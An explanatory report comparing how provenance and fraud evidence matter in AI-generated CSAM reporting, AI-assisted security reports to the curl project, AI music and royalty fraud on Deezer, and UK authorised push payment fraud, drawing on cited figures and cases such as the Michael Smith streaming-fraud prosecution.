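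Some companies now include more information in their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* summarises a letter that NCMEC wrote in August 2026. Amazon now has people confirm a match before reporting it, and its reports include the file, the file's name and the web address where Amazon found it. X.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sent 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC at first judged more than 90% of them inactionable because they contained so little about the user. The company has resubmitted them with more information, and its reports now include names, email addresses, login details and, where relevant, the prompt that a user typed to generate an image. A prompt is much better evidence of intent than an AI mark, and AI companies also rely on prompts when they police their own users.

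### When AI origin helps to find a child

Provenance does matter to an investigator who needs to know whether an unfamiliar image means there is a child to find. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* distinguishes fully synthetic material, which does not depict a specific child in danger, from partly synthetic material and from material made without AI. If police mistake a fully synthetic image for a photograph, they may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist. Mistaking a photograph for a fully synthetic image is worse, because police may stop looking for a real child.

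An AI detector alone is too unreliable a basis for choosing which images police can set aside. Suppose police receive 1,000 unfamiliar images, of which 100 are fully synthetic and the rest are photographs of real children, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 synthetic images and 45 photographs as AI-generated. If an officer set aside all 140 flagged images, almost a third of them would be photographs of real children.

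Watermarks and Content Credentials could be more dependable when they are present. Amazon adds both to the images its models generate, and says they can help police distinguish generated images from images of child victims. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt agree in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that marking helps police, researchers and safety teams, even though offenders have little reason to disclose that they used AI. But a genuine mark can appear on a photograph of a real child that somebody altered with AI, so police would still need to establish what the tool had done.

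Even when AI did make an image, a child may need help. NCMEC says that in 2024 and 2025 investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

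## AI-assisted bug reports to the curl project

The curl maintainers have usually recognised reports written with AI easily. In the spring of 2025 they had not yet seen a valid one. By the autumn of 2026 every report they received showed signs of AI, and some described real flaws in curl, which runs on billions of devices.

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and printers contain it, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, put the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). No company owns the project. Many contributors are volunteers, but Stenberg and a few others work on it full-time because some users pay for support.

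Anyone who suspects a security flaw in curl can report it. As Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a team of seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour, and several of them might then spend hours or days checking the claim. They dismissed most reports and treated some as ordinary bugs. When a flaw threatened security, they graded it low, medium, high or critical, fixed it and published a warning with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

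From April 2019, curl also paid for confirmed flaws through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports of flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels.

### How the share of real reports fell and recovered

In May 2025 somebody reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that he had wasted far too much time on it. He calls such reports slop, meaning junk that people generate with AI and send without checking.

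Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once described a real vulnerability, and that the figure had dropped to one in 20 or 30. His weekly emails at the end of 2025 are consistent with a decline. Six reports arrived through HackerOne in the week covered by *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, twelve in the week to 20 December and nine in the week to 27 December. The team confirmed two of the 27. curl stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

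Then the reports improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the team was again confirming 15 to 16% of reports, although almost all of them now involved AI.

| Period | Reports arriving | Signs of AI | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A quarter to a fifth of the May 2026 rate | Few | About 15% |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week in September | "Almost always" by late December | One in 20 or 30 |
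| March to May 2026 | Twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day by May | Almost every report | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Every report | No percentage published |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 in one email | All | 5 (11%) |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | Not stated | None |

The curl project confirmed a record number of flaws in the autumn. The team had cleared its inbox and confirmed 13 vulnerabilities when "the next wave hit", Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 13 September 2026. The release of 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. One was curl's first high-severity flaw in three years, and the project brought the release forward because of it, Stenberg explained in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Anthropic had found that flaw, according to *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026. By 17 November, Stenberg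 had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year. On 5 December, 19 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release.

Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source projects for flaws, and curl had asked to join. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that of the scan's 45 supposed vulnerabilities, five were confirmed, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The scan therefore found 41 real problems but mislabelled most of them. curl had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate is hard to compare with earlier rates. Among ordinary reports earlier in 2026, about 43% described a bug that was not a vulnerability. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten of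 those reports identified something worth fixing.

### What a ban on AI-written reports would have removed

If curl had rejected every report that looked AI-written, it would have lost no valid security reports as of May 2025, when Stenberg wrote that the project had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". By mid-December, AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The ban would still have removed mostly junk, but would also have started to remove real findings.

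The table applies the ban to 100 reports from each year. The 2025 column assumes that four of the 100 reports were real and that reporters used AI for one of those four and for 60 of the other 96. The 2026 column combines that spring's confirmation rate with that autumn's universal AI use.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 4 | 15 |
| of these, AI-written | 1 | 15 |
| Other reports | 96 | 85 |
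| of these, AI-written | 60 | 85 |
| Reports left after the ban | 39, including 3 vulnerabilities | None |

In the first column, signs of AI are 2.5 times as common among the unconfirmed reports (62.5%) as among the confirmed ones (25%). The ban raises the share of real vulnerabilities in the inbox from 4% to about 8%, but it also removes one real vulnerability. In the second column, signs of AI are equally common in both groups, and the ban removes all 15 vulnerabilities, along with about 43 ordinary bugs.

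The signs of AI use hardly changed. At FOSDEM Stenberg listed excessive politeness, perfect English, capital letters throughout the title, bullet points in threes and great length. In October 2026 he still found AI use "generally easy to tell" from a report's language, length and detail. Another clue is that strangers now send in near-identical detailed findings because they run similar tools. Nobody has measured how often he identifies AI use correctly.

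The connection between those signs and the quality of the report changed. The team wanted to know whether somebody had found a real flaw, and in early 2025 a chatbot's style was a good proxy for the answer. The models of the time invented functions and crashes, and people who checked their work had little reason to sound like a chatbot. Later the tools got better at finding flaws and competent researchers adopted them, but the reports kept the same style. This is proxy drift, in which a feature remains easy to detect while its link to what people care about weakens or disappears. A more accurate AI detector would not have helped curl, because it would have measured the same feature.

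### Declarations, bans and public shaming

curl's first countermeasures were aimed at AI use. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the announcement that Stenberg made in May 2025. Everyone who submitted a report had to state whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the text, and anyone who said yes could expect a series of questions to prove that a thinking person was involved. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. A reporter who answered honestly got extra work, and one who lied got none.

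The follow-up questions were more useful than the declaration because they tested whether the reporter understood the claim. But only reporters who declared AI use had to answer them, so a reporter could avoid the test by lying.

The same announcement included a promise to instantly ban anyone whose report the team judged to be AI slop. This rule depended partly on provenance and partly on quality, but it failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day.

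Stenberg said public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough to end the flood of bad reports. curl publishes reports once it has dealt with them, including the wrong ones, and Stenberg kept a list of examples of slop. Shaming penalizes whoever submits a bad report, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The penalty is high for a researcher with a reputation to protect but close to zero for someone using a throwaway account.

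### Cheap reports and the end of the rewards

Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that the problem was people rather than AI. Finding something to report used to take time and effort. Now anyone can ask a chatbot to find a flaw in curl and make it sound horrible, then submit the result. He thought people called every report critical because they hoped to get $10,000. In its notice about ending the bug bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

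Stenberg also said that many people sincerely believe a chatbot will find a real problem if they ask for one, and feel they should report it, so bad faith cannot explain all the reports. A sincere beginner and a person hoping for money could submit the same invented crash and take up the same amount of the team's time. The team did not need to know which of them had sent it, because the claim was false in either case.

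The economics favour the sender. A person who was right once in 30 attempts, and only about low-severity flaws, would have earned an average of about $17 per report, perhaps for a few minutes' work. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote a more extreme example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan.

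One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one that proved real. Reporters would have to be right half the time to break even. At the 2025 rate of confirmed vulnerabilities, they would have lost about $9 per report on average, which would deter junk reports. At the 2026 rate they would still lose about $7, so the scheme would also deter good researchers unless curl paid for ordinary bugs too.

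Removing the reward changed the incentive to submit reports without requiring curl to determine who or what had written them. The effect is hard to judge, partly because curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub on the same day. On 4 February Stenberg thought that dropping the rewards "may not make much difference". In *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 he reported fewer submissions but found it too early to say why, and slop was already turning up in the new inbox. By the end of the month the stream had "dried out substantially", Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026), but he suspected that some senders had not found the new address. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and the number of reports soon passed its old level.

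When someone asked what he had done to improve the quality, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Other projects' experience supports him. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, as saying that the Linux kernel's security list went from about ten reports a week, a number inflated by slop, to five to ten a day, most of them correct. curl's decision about rewards cannot have caused that. Another developer told Stenberg at FOSDEM that their project had never paid for reports and had still seen a 600% increase.

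Even so, the end of rewards may have kept away people who would have kept sending junk whatever tools they had. Nobody knows what reports curl would have received in the spring of 2026 if it had still been offering $10,000. Better models and the end of rewards came within weeks of each other, so the recovery can't be attributed to either alone. Neither reduced the workload for long. In May Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his working hours.

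### Evidence that the team can run

A reproducer is a piece of code or a set of commands that triggers a flaw. It is much stronger evidence than a description because a maintainer can run it and see what happens. The fake HTTP/3 report contained what looked like a crash record, but nobody who tried could reproduce the crash. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a bug. Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two", and that AI-assisted reports often include good reproducers.

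Automated tests serve a similar purpose for pull requests, the code changes that contributors propose. The project runs a large set of tests and uses AI review tools, and a maintainer still approves every change by hand. A failed test is a reason to reject a change whether a person or a model wrote the code.

But running code can only show that something goes wrong, and the team still has to decide whether it matters. Many recent findings depend on strange sequences of commands that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg finds both AI models and human reporters poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Good evidence solved the problem of invented flaws, but he notes in his slides that better reports take longer to assess, so the maintainers have more work than before.

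### Limits on volume, and public handling of minor flaws

In July 2026 the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, no emergency arose, and only one person emailed him a report despite the pause. September's reports showed that the pause had not solved the problem.

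Pull requests made with AI also rose steeply in the autumn. Some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations, and Stenberg suspected that they did not understand the changes they were proposing. He reported in *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 that curl had lowered its limit on open pull requests to two per contributor, whether or not they use AI, rather than banning AI-written code. A contributor with two open pull requests must now finish one before opening another, so producing code faster no longer lets them take up more of the reviewers' attention.

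Stenberg has not published figures that isolate the effect of the cap, but it does not seem to have driven people away. In *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026, he wrote that curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and that many of the newcomers clearly had help from AI. A ban would have turned those contributors away too.

The largest change took effect on 26 October. Under the policy in Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), people report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Each public report gets a label showing that the team has yet to assess it. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg invites anyone to comment or argue for a different verdict.

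The policy does not reduce the work each report requires, as Stenberg concedes, but it lets more people share that work and check the evidence. It also gives attackers, who can use the same AI tools as defenders, slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. He accepts that risk only for flaws that are "not terrible".

Within a month Stenberg reported some benefits. When the team decides that a report describes an ordinary bug, the report is already in the right place, and volunteers have been submitting fixes for such bugs. The number of reports fell in one week of November, but the public policy was less than a month old and one week is weak evidence. In *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026 he again described "quite a large amount" of reports, which GitHub had made harder to count. Anthropic had just sent 25 more findings, and the team put them aside until after the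 release.

### Stenberg's answer to "ignore the slop"

Many opponents of AI have urged Stenberg to ignore everything people make with it. Some object to the technology on ethical grounds, and curl's figures have no bearing on that objection. Stenberg replies in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that a vulnerability puts users at risk however somebody found it, so ignoring it would betray them. He also has customers who pay for secure releases. He no longer calls the reports slop, because they are typically accurate, "even if much too wordy".

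His remaining complaint is that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. He would like reporters to open with a short paragraph in their own words. The maintainers would save time and still get the finding, and a reporter who could not write such a paragraph would probably not understand the flaw.

curl cannot simply drop the minor reports. If it refuses a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue one. Stenberg's plan is to turn down more claims on the ground that the supposed flaw does not hurt any user or existing application.

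## AI-generated music and royalty fraud on Deezer

A music streaming service has to keep paying musicians, whereas the curl project could stop paying for reports. Deezer, which is based in Paris, now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days in June 2026, these tracks made up more than half of all new music uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In January 2025 they made up about 10%, according to a company filing (Deezer, 2025). AI tracks still get only 1 to 3% of plays. In 2025, up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent, meaning that someone had faked them to collect royalties.

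Deezer's other figures imply that at least two-thirds of the fake plays it caught in 2025 were of music that was not AI-generated, although the numbers above make AI music look like the cause of streaming fraud.

### How fake plays take money from a shared pool

A streaming service typically puts a percentage of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool in proportion to plays. Suppose a small service has $5,000 to share for a month in which subscribers play 1 million songs. Each play earns half a cent, so a band with 10,000 plays gets $50. If a fraudster adds 250,000 fake plays, the same $5,000 is split across 1.25 million plays, and each earns 0.4 cents. The fraudster gets $1,000. Every honest musician gets a fifth less for the same number of plays, so the band gets $40.

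Another 250,000 fake plays would bring the fraudster only $667 more, because they also dilute the value of the earlier ones. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) shows that this dilution limits the fraud even when a service cannot fully control it, because at some point an additional fake play earns less than it costs to produce. But the limit may be high, and honest musicians bear the losses until the fraudster reaches it. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025) cites an estimate that streaming fraud costs the industry $300 million a year.

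The fraud is profitable because a fake account can take more out of the royalty pool than its subscription puts in. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee among the musicians that subscriber played, no account could earn its owner more than it cost.

### One test for the track and another for the play

Deezer tests separately whether AI generated a track and whether a real listener played it. If its software classifies a track as AI-generated, Deezer labels the album and keeps the track out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. Deezer pays no royalties for plays it judges to be fake, whether or not AI generated the track, but genuine plays of AI tracks still earn royalties.

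The AI test looks for traces of the generating software. A music generator typically composes in a compressed form and then uses a decoder to expand the result into sound. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand et al., 2026) explains that this expansion leaves small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. People usually cannot hear these peaks, and their position depends on the decoder's design, not on the songs in its training data.

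In an earlier experiment at Deezer, reported in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed 25,000 real recordings through several decoders and trained a detector to tell the copies from the originals. It was right 99.8% of the time. Every "artificial" track in this test was a human performance that had gone through the software, so the detector was recognising a processing step, which has little to do with the music itself. It also flagged 99.9% of snippets from music that an AI model had generated from written prompts.

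Altering the sound can hide the traces. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, the detector caught only about 1 to 3% of the copies from two widely used types of decoder, though it still classified 99.4% of the real recordings correctly. Retraining on altered audio restored the accuracy, and Dugelay and colleagues have since designed a detector that remains nearly perfect on tracks whose speed has been changed. A changed speed does not prove that the uploader was trying to escape detection, because people also speed up songs to fit TikTok videos.

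Deezer says its catalogue detector may miss about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and mislabel fewer than nine human ones. The musicians whose tracks were mislabelled would lose recommendations and need a way to contest the label, but errors this rare hardly affect the totals.

Deezer does not explain in its announcements how it identifies fake plays or how often it gets them wrong, so its fraud figures are hard to check. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, because since January 2026 it has sold its AI detector to other companies, partly as a way to reduce fraud.

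### What the 2025 figures imply

The 85% fraud rate for plays of AI tracks is a peak. Deezer (2026) reported it in January and qualified it with "depending on the month", while Michigan Public (2025) had reported about 70% the previous August. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of plays in 2025 were fraudulent. The table applies these rates to 10,000 plays, using the peak rate for AI tracks.

| | If AI tracks get 1% of plays | If AI tracks get 3% of plays |
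|---|---|---|
| Fake plays of AI tracks | 85 | 255 |
| Genuine plays of AI tracks | 15 | 45 |
| Fake plays of other music | 715 | 545 |
| Genuine plays of other music | 9,185 | 9,155 |
| AI tracks' share of all fake plays | 11% | 32% |

On these figures, AI tracks account for 11 to 32% of fake plays and other music for the remaining 68 to 89%. The calculation assumes that Deezer's percentages all cover the same plays over the same period, and that its tests work equally well on both kinds of music. Because 85% and 3% are both maximums, 32% is an upper limit. But 11% is not a lower limit, since the average fraud rate for AI tracks may have been well below the peak. If the average were 70%, AI tracks would account for 9 to 26% of fake plays.

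Deezer classified at least 15% of the plays of AI tracks as genuine, or 30% if the average fraud rate was 70%. Some of these may be fraudulent plays that Deezer missed.

The AI flag is still strong evidence that a play is fake. The likelihood ratio in the table is about 65. In the 3% case, for example, AI tracks account for 32% of fake plays but only 0.5% of genuine ones. The flag for AI-made posts in the opening section's example had a ratio of about 2. But a service that only stopped paying for AI tracks would make many mistakes. In the 3% case, it would withhold payment for 255 fake plays and 45 genuine ones, and keep paying for 545 fake ones.

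Deezer's policy of leaving AI songs out of its playlists probably makes its AI flag look like a stronger sign of fraud. Moussallam of Deezer told Michigan Public that the company had wondered whether the songs belonged to a new musical niche or appealed to younger listeners, so it removed them from its playlists to find out how many people sought them out. Because real people discover music partly through recommendations, removing the songs leaves bots as a larger share of the audience. If 255 of 300 plays were fraudulent, the share would be 85%. If recommendations then tripled the genuine plays from 45 to 135 and the fraudulent plays stayed at 255, the share would fall to 65%.

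Deezer also concludes from its figures that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI tracks. But the figures measure plays, not how many uploaders are dishonest. AI tracks make up about half of uploads but at most 3% of plays, so many must have almost no audience, real or fake. A few people with many bots could produce most of the fake plays, while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears.

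### Signs of fake listening

According to *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, Spotify uses information such as the location of the internet connection and the pattern of listening to judge whether plays are legitimate. The US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) details patterns such a test might find. It describes an October 2017 email in which Smith, a musician from North Carolina, calculated that the 1,040 accounts in his scheme could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, they would earn about $1.2 million a year.

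| Signal | What Smith allegedly did | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar accounts | Ran up to 10,000 accounts under invented names, all from his home | Students in a hall of residence share an internet connection |
| Implausible hours | Had each account play a song about every 2¼ minutes, day and night | Somebody leaves music on in an empty room |
| Plays spread thinly | Divided the plays among thousands of songs | A listener enjoys obscure music |
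| Royalties that go to one person | Collected the royalties of a long list of invented artists | A record label represents many real artists |

By Smith's figures, each account would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. He paid for the accounts with debit cards in false names, and prosecutors traced $1.3 million in royalties that he had used to fund those cards. Using royalties to pay subscription fees is hard to explain as the behaviour of fans.

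These signals would look the same if the songs were human-made. Each can have an innocent explanation, so a service has reason to look at several together, for instance by combining them into a score, as banks do for payments.

Smith knew about some of these checks and tried to evade them. He used virtual private networks, which disguise an internet connection's location, and spread the plays across many songs because a single song with a huge, unexplained audience would attract attention. In December 2018 he told two associates they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around anti-fraud policies. By February 2024 he was boasting of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019. If he had 400,000 songs, that would be 10,000 plays each, or five or six a day over five years. So few plays would not make a song stand out, but the royalties still had to reach Smith.

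### How prosecutors showed Michael Smith's intent

Fake plays do not show that the musician ordered them. When a streaming platform accused Smith in 2019, he replied that he had "worked with promotion companies who claim to be legitimate". Another musician might say the same and be telling the truth, because a promoter can buy fake plays without the client's knowledge. The US Department of Justice therefore built its case on what Smith had written and done:

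- In 2017 he asked an associate to create accounts for him, with the instruction "Make up names and addresses".
- He told the company that supplied the debit cards that dozens of invented people were his employees.
- In October 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers musicians' work to streaming services, told him that several services had reported fake plays. He replied that there was no fraud whatsoever, and continued the scheme for years.
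- In March 2023 he promised another distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

Smith's scheme began without AI. He first used bots to play a music publicist's catalogue, and then tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he started working with the head of an AI music company, who was soon sending him thousands of tracks a week. Smith gave them randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball". The plays of both the publicist's catalogue and the AI songs were fraudulent because bots generated them.

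In the spring of 2023, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes certain songwriting royalties in the United States, stopped paying Smith and confronted him. His representatives falsely claimed that the works were "human-authored" and that he had not manipulated any plays. An AI detector could have contradicted the claim about authorship, but the collective needed listening data to show that plays were faked.

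A grand jury indicted Smith in 2024 for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, alleging that he had obtained more than $10 million. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, so no jury had to weigh the emails. On 6 October, federal judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, adds that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million. He told the court, "I broke the law, I lied, I cut corners".

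The indictment describes a fraud that Smith was running with human-made music before he used AI to expand it. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney whose office brought the case, overstated the technology's role in saying that Smith had "exploited super intelligence technology to generate a fraud".

Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters, which the prosecution disputed. Because royalties come from a shared pool, the loss was spread among so many people that few of them would notice their part, but together they still lost millions of dollars.

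### Services that ban AI music and services that allow it

Deezer began labelling AI music in June 2025. In July 2026, it announced that it would remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud, as well as AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months. Removing a track for fraud requires both of Deezer's tests, because the track must be AI-generated and have fake plays. Removing unplayed tracks doesn't address fraud, because they earn no royalties.

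Other services have gone further. According to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, Bandcamp has banned AI-generated tracks and Tidal pays nothing for them. Bandcamp mainly sells artists' music to fans, so its ban does more to define what it sells than to protect a royalty pool. Tidal's rule protects its royalty pool, but it also denies payment to musicians whose AI-made songs have real fans.

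Spotify has allowed AI-made music and relied more on rules about conduct. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) describes changes Spotify announced in late 2023, including charges for fraudulent plays and an end to royalties for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays. The threshold makes it harder to profit from spreading fake plays across many tracks. It would probably not have stopped Smith, because if he had 400,000 songs, each would have had about 2,000 plays a year. It also denies royalties to an honest beginner with 800 plays. The law firm Venable (2026) cites a streaming platform that names spam, impersonation and deception as the threats and has removed more than 75 million spam tracks. All three depend on what uploaders do and claim, and all are possible without AI.

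A rule against AI music can make fraud more expensive. Smith wrote in 2019, "I can't run the bots without content", and he could not get enough human-made music for the scale he wanted. Reliable detection at upload would have cut off his cheapest supply. But banning AI tracks or refusing to pay for them also gives uploaders a stronger reason to disguise them. The rule would also not stop bots from playing human-made songs.

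Services may also want to protect human musicians from competition, which is a different aim from stopping fraud. If millions of people come to enjoy AI songs, their genuine plays will take royalties from human musicians without any fraud. Deezer cites a study by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which estimates that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. A service that wants to reserve its royalty pool for people needs to know which tracks AI made. It must then defend excluding them as a policy about whom to pay, because evidence of fake plays would not justify withholding money for real ones.

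Provenance is most useful for informing listeners. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell AI songs from a human-made one in a blind test. In a later survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These are different groups, but the figures suggest that many listeners are mistaken about what their playlists contain.

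Deezer also plans to let users act on that information. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announces a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will hide fully AI-generated music from search results. Listeners who prefer music by people can use it without knowing whether the uploader is honest.

In the new survey, 80% of people also wanted labels on AI-assisted music. Deezer's current label covers only fully AI-generated tracks, and Deezer cannot simply use its detector to label AI-assisted ones. Afchar and colleagues warn against reading a detector's score as a percentage of AI content, and leave open how a detector should treat a song that mixes real and synthetic parts. A singer who records her own voice over an AI-made backing track would have to tell listeners about the AI herself.

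## Bank payments that are authenticated and still fraudulent

Deezer has to work out whether a person or a bot played a song, but a bank usually knows who sent a payment because the customer logged in with a passcode, fingerprint or face scan. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal lies to the customer about who will receive the money or what it is for, and the customer sends it. The security checks correctly identify the customer, but the payment is still fraudulent. Similarly, a signed purchase instruction to an AI agent can show who approved the purchase, but not whether that person was deceived.

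The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, divides these frauds into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim pays an impostor, as when a home buyer sends a deposit to someone posing as their solicitor. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is dishonest. Redirection made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Banks can catch some of it by checking that the payee's name matches the account, but that check doesn't stop someone who sells a fake investment and takes payment into an account in the right name.

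### Losses and refunds in the UK

UK victims lost £576.4 million to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% more than in the first half of 2025, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, made up about 69% of the 138,345 cases but only £66 million of the losses. Investment scams cost £126.3 million.

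The consumer group Which? said the rise in 2025 highlights "the growing sophistication of AI-driven scams". AI may well have contributed, but UK Finance's figures cannot show how much. UK Finance sorts scams into eight types by the story the criminal told, such as a romance or an unpaid invoice, and any of these stories can be told with or without AI.

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money to another UK account through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the main systems for immediate and high-value transfers. Victims have 13 months to claim up to £85,000. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms and gives vulnerable customers extra protection. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country requires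 such refunds.

In its July 2026 update, the Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms returned 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims during the first 18 months. UK Finance reports a lower refund rate of 65% for the first half of 2026, but its figures also include international payments, larger companies and sums above the limit.

An independent evaluation found that the policy brought a net benefit in its first year and reduced fraud by £73 million, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). This is compatible with the rise in UK Finance's total, which covers more kinds of payment. Total losses can also rise while a policy reduces fraud, if they would have risen more without it.

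Guaranteed refunds could make customers careless. The regulator sees no sign of this, since firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. That evidence is indirect, because a firm may find it cheaper to refund a careless customer than to argue. Refunds also create an opportunity for what Frontier Economics (2026) calls first-party fraud, in which a customer falsely claims to have been scammed. The payment record alone may look the same as a real victim's.

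Of about 438,300 claims, about 301,500 qualified for a refund. A bank can turn down a claim if it concerns a civil dispute. A builder who takes a deposit, runs out of money and abandons the job has broken a contract, whereas one who never meant to do the work has committed fraud. In both cases the bank knows who paid, who received the money and that the customer lost it, but it still has to find out what the builder intended when taking the deposit.

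### What banks can see before the money leaves

A bank looks for signs that someone is directing its customer and that the receiving account exists to collect stolen money, because it cannot see the criminal's intentions or, often, even the criminal.

| Signal | Who can see it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to this payee | Sending bank | The customer has hired a new plumber |
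| Unusually large amount | Sending bank | The customer is buying a car |
| Remote-access software in use | Sending bank, through its app or website | A daughter is helping her father from another city |
| Phone call in progress | Mobile network, which can alert the bank | The customer is checking an invoice with the supplier |
| Recently opened receiving account | Receiving bank | The payee has just started a business |
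| Money moves on within minutes | Receiving bank | The payee's rent is due |

Phone calls and remote access matter because some criminals coach their victims through the payment or take control of the screen. UK Finance describes Scams Signal, a scheme in which mobile networks send banks real-time warnings. *VodafoneThree's new security process blocked two million SMS fraud messages* (Hale, 2026) reports on one network's collaboration with banks.

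The last signal usually comes too late to stop the first payment. It can still help the receiving bank freeze the remaining funds and identify a money mule, someone who receives and passes on stolen funds. Rapid transfers look the same whether the mule knows the money is stolen or believes they have taken a job processing payments.

Slow scams produce fewer of these signals. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025. Investment scams often start with small sums, and by the time the amounts grow, the payee is no longer new. Victims who trust the seller tend to ignore warnings. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that remote-access fraud has declined as criminals rely more on persuasion. A bank that waited for signs of remote access would miss many of these payments.

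Bank staff can sometimes get better evidence by asking customers about a payment. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work came into a branch because the company wanted another £15,000. They said the company had cold-called them and been very pushy, and they had no contract. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested two people on suspicion of fraud. The customers had made the earlier payments with a card and PIN, so there was no reason to doubt their identity.

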